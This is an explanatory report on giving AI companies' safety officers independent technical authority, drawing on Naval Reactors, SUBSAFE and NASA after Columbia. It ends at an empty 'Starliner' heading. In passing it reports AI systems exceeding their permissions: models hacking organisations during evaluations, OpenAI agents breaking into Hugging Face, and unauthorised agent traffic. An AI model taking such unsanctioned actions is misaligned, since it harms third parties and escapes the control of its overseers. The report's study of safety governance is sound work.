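# Independent Technical Authority for AI Safety Officers, on the Model of Naval Reactors

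## What is independent technical authority, and what is it meant to prevent?

Independent technical authority is the power to make technical decisions that the people responsible for delivering a product cannot overrule. The person or office that holds it is outside the chain of managers who answer for the budget and the launch date. The US Navy runs its nuclear propulsion plants this way. Some people now want the safety leads of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, to have similar authority over training, internal use and release.

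Independent technical authority is meant for disputes like this one. A safety lead at an AI company has reviewed the test results for a new model and thinks the model is not ready. In some runs it did things nobody had asked it to do, and nobody can yet explain why. The executive in charge of the launch has read the same results, thinks the problem is minor and wants to ship next week. That executive also sets the lead's pay and decides whether the lead keeps the job. The lead can write a memo or argue in a meeting, but both know that the model will ship unless the executive is persuaded.

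In August 2026, after three people in safety and ethics roles had left OpenAI within weeks, Tom's Guide asked in *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* who inside the company has the power to say a model has gone too far. The article gave no evidence that the departures had a common cause, but the question is valid even if they didn't.

### Line management and the cost of delay

Line management is the chain of managers responsible for delivering the product on time and within budget. It includes the launch executive and everyone above them, up to the chief executive. The job is legitimate, but responsibility for schedule and budget can compromise how a manager handles a technical warning.

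The cost of delay is certain and comes soon, and the manager is held responsible for it. The harm a safety warning describes may never happen, and if it does, much of it will fall on people outside the company. Suppose a warning has a one in fifty chance of being right, the harm would be $10 billion, and waiting costs $100 million. The expected harm is $200 million, so waiting is the better choice. But if only a tenth of the harm would fall on the company, its expected loss from shipping is $20 million, and a manager who honestly calculates what is best for the company will ship. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has even less reason to wait.

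AI companies feel this pressure strongly because they compete so closely. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called six weeks "substantial" because US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that a delay does not always lower a company's share price, but one day's trading in a stock eleven days old is weak evidence.) David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he left, described the company as one that "springs from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Engadget's summary in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. This is one critic's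 account, though he had worked on the launches.

Investigators have studied the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in much more detail. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for images of the damage, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in its *Report Volume I*, called this an inverted burden of proof, because the managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. The engineers' task was even harder because the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects their damage model was designed for.

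Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without causing the loss of one, so the managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They also had a construction schedule for the International Space Station to keep. The Board did not accuse them of knowingly risking the crew's lives.

NASA had safety staff, but they were largely silent. The Board attributed this to how the agency had organised them. Each program "bought" safety services from NASA's space centres, so the shuttle program paid for the people who were supposed to check it. One division chief at Johnson Space Center held safety roles for the centre, the program and headquarters at the same time, and had to independently assess his own activities. *NASA Is Chided for Faults in Safety Teams* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reported that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, had already told Congress that engineering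 specialists might be too closely tied to the shuttle program to give an independent view.

The Board's proposed remedy is the clearest available definition of independent technical authority. It wanted an engineering office that would set the technical standards, hold the sole power to waive them, decide what counts as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the office directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

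This office would have more power than an auditor, who checks whether managers followed the rules, because it would set the rules and grant any exceptions. The power to grant exceptions mattered a lot at NASA, which had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed shuttle items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew. At an AI company, the equivalent powers are setting the threshold that triggers extra safeguards, granting exceptions to it, and deciding whether an odd incident was minor. If the launch executive holds all three, a safety lead will rarely get to use a veto over the launch itself.

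A separate safety office may hear about problems only after the important choices are made. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI had been moving safety work closer to the researchers who build its models, which lets safety staff catch problems earlier. A separate office may also be too cautious, since an officer who is unaffected by delay has little reason to weigh it. The Board's answer to excessive caution was to give technical staff a voice "equal to yet independent of" the program managers', so that each side argues for what it is responsible for. On late involvement, it pointed out that in the Navy's reactor program the technical authority is itself responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate oversight group.

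Independent technical authority is needed even under a good chief executive, so that safety doesn't depend on that person's decisions. Amodei delayed a training run, by his account without any particular incident forcing him to, but a company can't count on its top managers always doing so. After the Columbia accident, SpaceNews quoted Gehman looking ahead a year or 18 months, to when "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", and saying that he did not want safety to rely on top managers stepping in.

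### The decisions at stake

A safety officer at an AI company could have a say over four kinds of decision, which differ in how much anyone knows at the time.

**Starting or resuming a training run.** Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on large clusters of chips. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Before it starts there is no model to test, so arguments about whether to start are mostly about the company's preparations. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic used its six-week pause to move technical staff onto safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect the weights from theft. Resuming a paused run is easier to judge because there is already a partly trained model to examine.

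**Running hazardous evaluations.** To find out whether a model can break into computers, evaluators give it tools and tell it to try, so the test can cause the damage it was supposed to measure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such cases from 2026. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations, Google disclosed hacks of three companies and Meta of one, and OpenAI's agents got into the AI firm Hugging Face. In each case, someone had to decide whether to run the test and how well to isolate it.

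**Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Employees may use the model to write code or to work on the next model. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it has no launch date and no customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, described its governance as apparently absent. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.

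**Public release.** A company can later withdraw a model it offers through an app or a paid connection, but it cannot take back published weights. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Release gets the most attention, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which incidents to class as minor, that together make release close to inevitable.

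In practice, decisions about training, research use and release are made separately. In its announcement of 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the start of a training run and added a wait before research use, each on separate terms. An officer with an absolute veto over release would have had no say in the other two decisions.

### Decision rights

A decision right is what someone in a given role may do about a decision. The weakest is the right to give an opinion, and the strongest is the right to halt work so that nobody in the company can restart it.

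| Right | Example |
|---|---|
| Consultation | The launch executive must ask the safety lead's view before release, and may ignore it. |
| Recommendation | The safety lead formally advises a delay, and the chief executive decides. |
| Concurrence | The release cannot go ahead until the safety lead signs. |
| Stop | The safety lead halts a training run that is under way, and the chief executive can restart it. |
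| Stop with no appeal inside the company | The safety lead halts the run, and only a body outside the company can restart it. |

The main difference is between an officer who can only recommend and one whose concurrence is required, and loose wording often hides it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop a system, and they explicitly exclude anyone who can only recommend stopping or request a delay. *Who is Zico Kolter?*, in The Independent, described OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as able to halt releases, but Kolter, who chairs it, gave as an example of its powers that it can "request delays of model releases". Whether such a request is binding depends on the committee's formal powers.

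Concurrence is a required agreement, without which an action may not go ahead. If a safety lead runs out of time to reach a decision, a launch that requires their concurrence is delayed, whereas one that requires only consultation can proceed. Requiring concurrence need not take responsibility away from the manager. NASA, in *Office of Chief Engineer*, describes a technical authority that approves waivers to the requirements it is responsible for, while the program manager remains responsible for the safe conduct and success of the project.

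A concurrence right works only at a checkpoint. In 2002 a RAND-supported task force suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight, which would have let it block any launch. The Columbia investigators thought this imperfect and wanted the office to be able to intervene after launch too, when an anomaly occurs. That power is a stop right, and its holder can use it only after learning that something is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A stop right would have been of little use between those dates. An officer therefore needs both rights, and needs good information to use the stop right.

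An override is someone else's decision to set aside the safety authority's ruling. At NASA, program managers and technical authorities report through separate lines that meet at the Administrator, the head of the agency. Disputes between them rise one level at a time on both sides, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. Staff can also carry a formal dissent up to the Administrator (NASA, 2023, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*). This protects an engineer from an immediate boss, but the final decision still belongs to someone who is also responsible for the schedule. In an AI company with the same design, that person would be the chief executive.

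A company can also override the safety officer quietly, by replacing the officer, understaffing the office, or wording the list of triggers so that no real model ever meets them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

### Six questions to ask of any safety role

A job title reveals very little about any of this. Six questions get at it better:

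1. **Which decisions does it cover?** Release alone, or also training, hazardous evaluations and internal deployment?
2. **What right does it hold?** The same person may have a concurrence right over release and only a right to be consulted about training.
3. **Who can overrule it?** If someone can, it matters whether they must give reasons in writing and whom they must tell.
4. **Who appoints and removes its holder?** An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will holds any veto at the chief executive's pleasure.
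5. **Who pays the holder?** This includes the office's budget, and any bonus or shares that gain value when the product ships.
6. **Who backs the role from outside?** Without a backer beyond the company's control, the company that granted the authority can rewrite it.

Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy office responsible for US naval nuclear propulsion, oversees the propulsion plants from research and design to disposal, which the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* calls "cradle-to-grave responsibility". It sets the limits within which the fleet operates its reactors, and ship and fleet commanders cannot set those limits aside. Under Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), the President must approve the director's appointment, the term is eight years, and the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy must both agree to end it early. A provision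 of the U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps the order in force until a law changes it. The program is publicly funded, and the Columbia investigators noted that it keeps technical and funding authority separate from program management. By 2003 the nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia investigators attributed part of that record to reactor design and relentless training, so the director's authority does not explain all of it.

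## How does Naval Reactors keep authority that commanders cannot override?

Naval Reactors keeps its authority mainly by making the technical decisions itself, so ship and fleet commanders rarely have a technical decision to override. The legal basis is Executive Order 12344, which President Ronald Reagan signed on 1 February 1982. The order put one person in charge of nearly all technical work on naval reactors, across two government departments, and made that person hard to dismiss. It does not contain the words "veto" or "override", and it has no procedure for settling a dispute between the director and an admiral who wants a ship at sea.

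### The executive order

Most of the protection is in the first four of the order's ten sections. According to the Reagan Library text, the program consists of two units, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Department of the Navy, and the same person must head both. This limits what a Navy superior can do to the director, because the laboratories that design the reactors belong to the Energy Department, where a Navy order has no force.

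Section 2 requires the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, so a President can't appoint a political ally or a good manager who lacks them. The director may be a civilian or a retired officer, though every director since 1982 has been an admiral.

Under Section 3, the President must approve the director's appointment to an eight-year term, which is as long as two presidential terms. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy must both agree to extend the term or end it early. If the director angered the fleet by keeping a submarine in port, the Secretary of the Navy could not end the term without persuading the Secretary of Energy, who gains very little when a submarine sails on time.

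The rule protects the director from one hostile superior, but not from both Secretaries acting together. Section 3 lists no permitted reasons for dismissal, so they don't have to show misconduct, and nothing in the order obliges them to inform Congress. Both serve at the President's pleasure, so a determined President could probably get a director removed.

Under Section 4, a naval officer who becomes director is nominated for the grade of Admiral, the four-star rank that fleet commanders hold, so fleet commanders do not outrank the director. A civilian director's pay is set at appointment, which leaves less room to reward or punish the director later.

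Sections 5, 7 and 8 set out the work, from research and design through procurement, construction, testing, refuelling and maintenance to disposal. The director both prescribes and enforces the safety standards. The Navy also needs the director's agreement on the selection, training, qualification and assignment of the people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors, so it cannot put someone in charge of a reactor without that agreement.

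Sections 6 and 9 cover the director's access to senior officials and plant personnel. In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, and can go straight to the Secretary. The director has a similar right in the Energy Department. The director also has direct access to everyone who operates or maintains a plant, and so can find out that something is wrong by questioning a reactor operator, without asking the operator's commander.

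### How the order became law

On 19 October 1984, Congress enacted that the provisions of the Naval Reactors executive order "shall remain in force until changed by law", according to the U.S. Code. A President can normally revoke an earlier executive order with a signature, but would now need a new statute to put the reactors back under ordinary Navy command.

In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, an Energy Department agency that also looks after nuclear weapons, and the director of Naval Reactors became one of its deputy administrators. The original order had the director report to the Secretary of Energy through an Assistant Secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director now reports through the agency's Administrator and keeps direct access to the Secretary. But the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security*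 excludes Naval Reactors' functions from the Administrator's authority.

In 2003 Congress placed the 1984 provision in title 50 of the U.S. Code, as section 2511. On 18 December 2025 it repealed that section and moved the provision to title 10, which covers the armed forces, as section 6102. The sentence in force is identical to the one it replaced, and it was unchanged in a copy of the Code checked for updates on 22 April 2026. Official publications from before the 2025 move still cite section 2511, but the director's powers have not changed.

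### How the authority works day to day

Headquarters staff at Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, make all major technical decisions on design, procurement, operations, maintenance, training and logistics, according to the program's 2025 handbook. Headquarters engineers also write the standards and specifications for all the program's work. A captain decides where the ship goes and how it fights, but runs the reactor within limits that headquarters has set.

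Naval Reactors' control extends to its suppliers. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories, with nearly 8,000 staff between them, work only on naval nuclear propulsion, and Naval Reactors chooses the contractor that runs them. It chose Fluor Marine Propulsion, under contracts meant to provide ten years of stability, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*. A second contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the heavy components, which take four to eight years to make. These firms get their reactor work from the director's office, so they have little reason to cut corners to please a fleet commander.

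Headquarters also keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, prototype reactors, shipyards and main contractors to monitor the work. NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident were in a weaker position because the shuttle program they oversaw paid for them.

Naval Reactors also selects and tests the officers who run the reactors. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), Houston told a Senate subcommittee that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, a practice that dates back to the program's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover. Those accepted spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor. They must qualify there before they join a ship, then qualify again on board. Later they must pass an engineering examination that headquarters administers. Before commanding a nuclear-powered ship, an officer must also complete a course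 at headquarters.

Naval Reactors writes the operating limits for reactors, teaches them to future captains, and must approve each captain before he or she takes command. This may do more to keep captains from overriding those limits than any clause in Executive Order 12344, which sets out the office's authority.

Crews are also examined at sea. The Atlantic and Pacific fleets have each had a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, which tests whether a crew can run its plant safely. Four of the seven directors since 1982 had earlier served on one of these boards. The boards are named after the fleets, so the operating side of the Navy takes part in the checking.

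Naval Reactors also has its own appropriation, which the Department of Energy (2025) listed separately in its budget request for fiscal year 2026. The director argues for it in person before Congress, as Houston did in April 2026. The Navy pays for some of the propulsion work from its own budget, including tests of the electric drive for the new Columbia-class submarines, but a fleet commander who is unhappy with the director cannot interfere with the laboratories' funding.

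### Rickover and the limits of being right

The stated purpose of Reagan's order was to preserve the "structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program in the past". Rickover had developed them over 33 years, and the order took effect the day after he left.

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. On 4 August 1948 it made him head of a new Nuclear Power Branch in the Bureau of Ships, the office responsible for ship design. Early in 1949 he also took a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency solely responsible for developing atomic energy. The two bodies then agreed that he would run the reactor projects for both.

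Rickover could now ask for a reactor as a naval officer and handle the request as a commission official. A superior in the Bureau who wanted to slow him down had to oppose the commission as well. The first two sections of the executive order put this arrangement in writing.

Rickover's two posts protected him less than they protected the project. Navy selection boards passed him over for promotion to rear admiral in 1951 and again in 1952. Under the Navy's rules he would have had to retire in mid-1953, before Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea. The ordinary personnel system was about to remove him without anyone having to overrule his technical decisions.

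Congress kept the Navy from forcing Rickover to retire. Members who had followed the submarine project complained, and early in 1953 the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotions of 39 other captains while it investigated. The Navy then convened a board with instructions to choose an engineering captain experienced in nuclear propulsion, a description that closely fit Rickover. He became a rear admiral that summer, and Nautilus went to sea in January 1955. He stayed on well past the normal retirement age through repeated two-year extensions, until the Reagan administration declined to grant another.

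The Navy was about to retire Rickover even though he had the technical knowledge and his project was going well. The Senate could help because the Navy needed its consent to promote other officers. An AI company's safety lead has no such body to turn to. Rickover's is also only one case, and a selected one, because he became prominent enough for the Navy to name two submarines after him, while officers who lost similar fights are much harder to find in the record.

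### The directors since 1982

Seven people have held the post since the order took effect.

| Director | In office | Length | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 to October 1988 | 6 years 8 months | Retired |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 to September 1996 | 7 years 11 months | Retired |
| Frank "Skip" Bowman | September 1996 to November 2004 | 8 years 1 month | Retired |
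| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 to November 2012 | 8 years | Retired |
| John Richardson | November 2012 to August 2015 | 2 years 9 months | Chief of Naval Operations |
| James Caldwell | August 2015 to January 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Retired |
| William Houston | January 2024 to present | | In office |

(The program's handbook gives both 10 and 12 January 2024 for Houston's start. The ceremony took place on 10 January, according to the U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024).)

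There is no public sign that the two Secretaries have ever dismissed a director. McKee left 16 months early, at 59 and after 41 years of service, and his official biography gives no reason beyond retirement. Richardson, the clearest early departure, left for the job that the director reports to. His move shows a gap in the protection, because a director who hopes for promotion has a reason to please the Navy's leaders, however hard he is to dismiss. The other five retired from the service when they left, so they had less reason to please them if they expected to retire.

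Directors could still hope for a position in industry after they retire. Caldwell, a former director, joined the board of the engineering company Fluor in August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Fluor Adds Former Naval Nuclear Propulsion Director To Board*. A Fluor subsidiary runs the laboratories he used to supervise. He joined more than two years after retiring, and the appointment is not evidence of a favour, but the order has no rule about a director's later employment.

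The succession from Caldwell to Houston shows a drawback of relying on politicians. President Biden nominated Houston in May 2023, when Senator Tommy Tuberville was blocking all military promotions over a Pentagon policy on travel expenses, a dispute unrelated to reactors. The Senate took about six months to confirm him, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. Caldwell's eight-year term ended that August, but he stayed until January.

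### The safety record and what it leaves out

By December 2024 the program had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and was running 97 reactors. Its handbook claims the program has never had a reactor accident, nor a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* reports over 179 million miles travelled on nuclear power.

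The environmental figures are just as good. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity was released within 12 miles of shore in each of the last 55 years. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender work for the program, though, and Houston approved the report. Outside the program, the Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed US harbours and got results consistent with the Navy's, and Johns Hopkins, Yale and New York University have studied the health of shipyard workers and submariners. By the program's account, none of those studies linked radiation exposure to a cancer risk.

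Zero accidents in 7,600 reactor-years is weaker statistical evidence than it sounds, because it is consistent with a rate as high as about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 26 years for a fleet of 97 reactors. This limit comes from the rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *n* trials, the highest rate consistent with the data, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

Civilian power reactors, a rough comparison, have had five large meltdowns worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the US Navy would have expected about two meltdowns and had roughly a one-in-seven chance of having none. Naval reactors are much smaller and do a different job, so this comparison is weak evidence. The Soviet navy may be a better comparison. It ran nuclear submarines in the same decades and had several reactor accidents,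 including a loss of coolant on K-19 in 1961 that killed eight of the crew within weeks. Running naval reactors therefore did not guarantee a clean record, though the two navies differed in much more than who had authority over their reactors.

The record also leaves out two lost submarines, since neither loss counts as a reactor accident. Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, and Scorpion in May 1968 with 99. The Navy's court of inquiry thought it likely that a pipe on Thresher had failed and let in seawater, which probably affected the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. That left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface.

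If that account is right, the reactor shut down as its designers intended, and the shutdown helped sink the ship. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. An office with authority over one part of a system may protect that part at the expense of the whole. The Navy set up a separate certification program, SUBSAFE, for most of the rest of the submarine.

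Houston told the Senate subcommittee that the program also has about $7 billion in environmental clean-up liabilities, a significant portion of them for inactive facilities.

### Two failures

In February 2014 the Navy disclosed that instructors at its reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to qualification exams. In August it said it was expelling at least 34 sailors and that the cheating had gone on since at least 2007. The Navy found out because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. The program's case for its own safety rests heavily on training, yet its own checks missed cheating by its instructors for about seven years. Independence from the fleet did not help, because the problem was inside the program.

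In May 1985, three years after Rickover retired, Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat yard built many of the submarines he supervised. A Navy board valued the gifts at more than $67,000 over 16 years. Rickover said that no gift had ever affected his decisions, and he was a famously harsh critic of his contractors. But few people will question an officer who is hard to remove. The eight-year term in the executive order therefore protects directors while also making sure that they leave.

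### Owning a technology and checking it

Naval Reactors has to deliver working reactors itself, rather than check the safety of someone else's. Houston led the sea trials of two Virginia-class submarines in 2025. He told the Senate that the Columbia class was the Navy's top acquisition priority, and that every reactor component for the first ship would reach the shipyard in 2026. That August he visited a shipyard to congratulate a team for finishing a submarine's refuelling almost four weeks early (DVIDS, *Adm. Houston Visits PNSY, Recognizes Team Excellence*).

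The director of Naval Reactors cares about schedules and is even a kind of line manager. The Columbia investigators admired Naval Reactors, but the independent engineering office they proposed for NASA would have had no responsibility for schedule or cost, and so much less ownership of the program than the director has.

Delivery pressure can corrupt a launch executive's judgement, but it doesn't corrupt the director's, probably in part because the program is responsible for its reactors for decades. The reactor in a Virginia-class submarine has to last 33 years without refuelling, and the laboratories support an aircraft carrier for over 50. If the program accepts a bad weld to meet a date, it has to repair the weld later, perhaps under the same director. An AI executive who ships a flawed model may be working on its successor within months.

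The director also doesn't run the missions. The fleet may urgently need a ship to sail this week, but it can't change the reactor's limits. The crew sleeps close to the reactor, so the Navy, unlike an AI company, would itself bear much of the harm from a failure.

In most versions of the idea, a safety officer at an AI company would work alongside the people building the model, with authority to sign off on it but no responsibility for making it work.

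An AI safety officer would know less than the headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors, who write the specifications and so know what a component is supposed to do before anyone tests it. The officer would learn about a training run mostly from the team that wants to continue it. NASA's Debris Assessment Team was in a similar position when managers refused its request for pictures of Columbia. An officer could partly make up for this with their own technical staff, access to the model and the training logs, and enough computing power to run tests without asking permission.

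A safety officer would also have fewer options than the director of Naval Reactors. If a reactor design fails a test, the director can order a redesign and has laboratories to do it. A safety officer can only refuse and leave others to fix the problem, which makes every objection look like an obstacle. Colleagues may also trust the refusals less, because the officer loses nothing from delay, whereas everyone knows that Houston wants a ship at sea even when he holds it in port.

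Standards are a harder problem. Naval Reactors can set limits for a reactor because engineers understand in detail how one fails, but nobody can yet write a comparable specification for the behaviour of a large AI model. The Navy's engineers also started without one, because the technology for a shipboard reactor did not exist in 1946. They worked out the standards by building and running prototypes. If that is how technical standards come about, an officer kept away from the building work will struggle to write good ones. AI safety officers would also have much less time, because AI companies release new models every few months, and a careful headquarters that has to approve everything could become a bottleneck.

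A weakness of ownership is that owners judge their own work. Naval Reactors trains the operators, administers the engineering exam and approves the report on its own environmental effects. These internal checks weren't enough at Charleston. A separate checker is better placed to notice dangers that the builders no longer recognize, just as NASA's managers no longer saw foam strikes as a danger.

A faithful copy of Naval Reactors would give the protection to the person who runs training. The company would choose that person for technical knowledge and appoint them for eight years. Two bodies with different interests would have to agree to dismiss them, and the job would cover each model from its first training run to its retirement. Someone else would run the business. This would be a much bigger change than appointing a chief safety officer, and it would put a great deal of trust in one researcher.

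A partial version seems more practical. The officer could own the parts of the work that don't require building the model, such as the dangerous-capability tests, the isolated systems those tests run on, and the controls on access to the model's weights. If only the officer's staff could release the weights to a new group of users, a launch team could not go ahead by ignoring the officer's objection. The officer would still depend on the builders to repair a bad model.

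### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | All technical decisions about naval propulsion reactors, from research to disposal, and who may operate them. It does not decide where a ship goes. |
| What right does it hold? | It makes the technical decisions itself. It also has a right of concurrence over the selection and assignment of reactor personnel. |
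| Who can overrule it? | No ship or fleet commander. The order contains no appeal procedure, so pressure would have to come from the Chief of Naval Operations, the two Secretaries or the President. Congress can change the law. |
| Who appoints and removes its holder? | The two Secretaries appoint the director for eight years with the President's approval. Both must agree to end the term early, but they need no particular reason. |
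| Who pays the holder? | The federal government. The program has its own appropriation in the Energy Department's budget, plus Navy money. |
| Who backs the role from outside? | Congress, which has kept the order in force by statute since 1984, and the President. Each department also limits what the other can do to the director. |

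## What happened when other organisations copied the arrangement?

No organisation has copied Naval Reactors whole. Several have tried to keep technical decisions away from the people responsible for meeting deadlines, mostly after an accident, but each left out some protection that the director of Naval Reactors has. The US Navy's submarine safety program has an excellent record. NASA built the engineering authority that the Columbia investigators asked for and soon redesigned it, but some of the complaints made in 2003 came up again after the Starliner flight of 2024. Britain's armed forces got an aviation regulator but withheld one important power from it. At Boeing, employees certified aircraft on the government's behalf while the company's managers set their pay. That is nearly the opposite of the Naval Reactors arrangement, which makes it a useful contrast.

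### SUBSAFE

Through its SUBSAFE program, the US Navy certifies that a submarine can keep water out and can return to the surface if some gets in. The program covers the hull and the systems exposed to sea pressure, not the reactor. It is separate from Naval Reactors and is run by another office in the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and repairs the Navy's ships.

The Navy started SUBSAFE in 1963, within months of losing the submarine Thresher. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints and found about 14% of them substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher sailed with more than 400 bad joints. The new program therefore concentrated on proof, and the Navy would not certify a submarine until its builders produced records showing that each critical part was made of the right material and had been tested.

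The Navy gradually divided power over this work among three parties. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule and decides what to build, but may choose only among options that the technical authority accepts. The technical authority, a group of senior engineers, sets the requirements and rules on any departure from them. The safety and quality assurance office audits the work and the records, and must be satisfied before the submarine can be certified.

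Suppose a valve reaches the shipyard two weeks before a deadline without the papers proving which alloy it contains. The program manager can wait for another valve, or ask the engineers to accept a laboratory test in place of the papers. If he installs it anyway, the auditors should find that the papers are missing. If the three parties cannot settle a dispute, it goes to admirals who are also responsible for delivering ships.

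Naval Reactors, by contrast, has no separate safety office. A joint NASA and Navy study team found that critical decisions at Naval Reactors need the concurrence of every technical manager concerned as well as the program manager (NASA, 2003). The Navy therefore uses both a design in which the owner of the technology decides and one in which separate parties check each other.

SUBSAFE also slackened. In testimony to Congress in October 2003, which SpaceRef published, the Navy described a review that became more urgent after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy responded with stricter compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that every employee hears about Thresher again at annual safety training, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident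 Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea (Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified). In January 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the boat surfaced and returned to port.

These numbers somewhat overstate the program's effect. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. Cochino sank after battery explosions and Stickleback after a collision, so Thresher is the only postwar loss before SUBSAFE to the kind of failure the program is mainly meant to prevent. One sinking is too few to establish a "before" rate. Steel, welding and inspection methods also improved over the same decades. The program probably helped, but the record isn't enough to separate the effect of dividing powers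 from the effect of testing pipes.

### NASA's two versions

NASA was studying SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia. A joint team of NASA and Navy safety officials began work in August 2002, and NASA (2002) set out the team's interim findings that December, a month before Columbia's last launch.

As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounted, the presidential commission on Challenger had already asked in 1986 for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority. Government auditors objected in 1990 that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were checking. A review team in 1999 again found too little independence. In testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA's safety advisory panel said that program managers had traditionally been able to waive safety requirements, and that this power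 should move to an independent safety organisation.

The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that Stephen Turcotte, one of the Columbia investigators, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The investigators wanted NASA to produce a detailed plan for an independent engineering authority before the shuttle flew again, and then to report on it to Congress every year. They expected resistance, and acknowledged that only the White House and Congress could enforce any of this.

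NASA's first version, in place by early 2005, followed the recommendation fairly closely. The chief engineer at headquarters held the technical authority and delegated it by written warrant to senior engineers, each responsible for a system such as the shuttle or a discipline such as structures. Headquarters paid for the work. Program managers needed a warrant holder's approval to depart from a technical requirement.

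The warrants lasted about two years. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, replaced them with the present system, which NASA wrote into its program management rules in 2007. Engineering authority now runs from the chief engineer through the directors of NASA's centres to the engineers assigned to each program, with separate lines for safety and for crew health. Money for these posts still comes from outside the programs. There was a good argument for the change, since most of NASA's engineers work at the centres and a warrant holder with a small staff had to rely on them anyway. But centre directors need large programs to keep their engineers employed, so the redesign moved authority closer to people with an interest in keeping those programs going.

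In June 2006, during this redesign, Administrator Michael Griffin overruled both of his senior technical officers. Foam had come off the fuel tank again on the first flight after Columbia. At the readiness review for the next launch, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor declined to approve it because foam might still break off one part of the tank. Griffin reasoned that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station until a rescue, so the danger was to the vehicle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision on that ground, and Discovery landed safely in July. Neither officer could have stopped the launch, but Griffin had to make the decision himself, against recorded objections, which no shuttle manager had to do in January 2003.

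The shuttle's 22 safe flights after Columbia are very weak evidence about either version of the arrangement. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### Starliner

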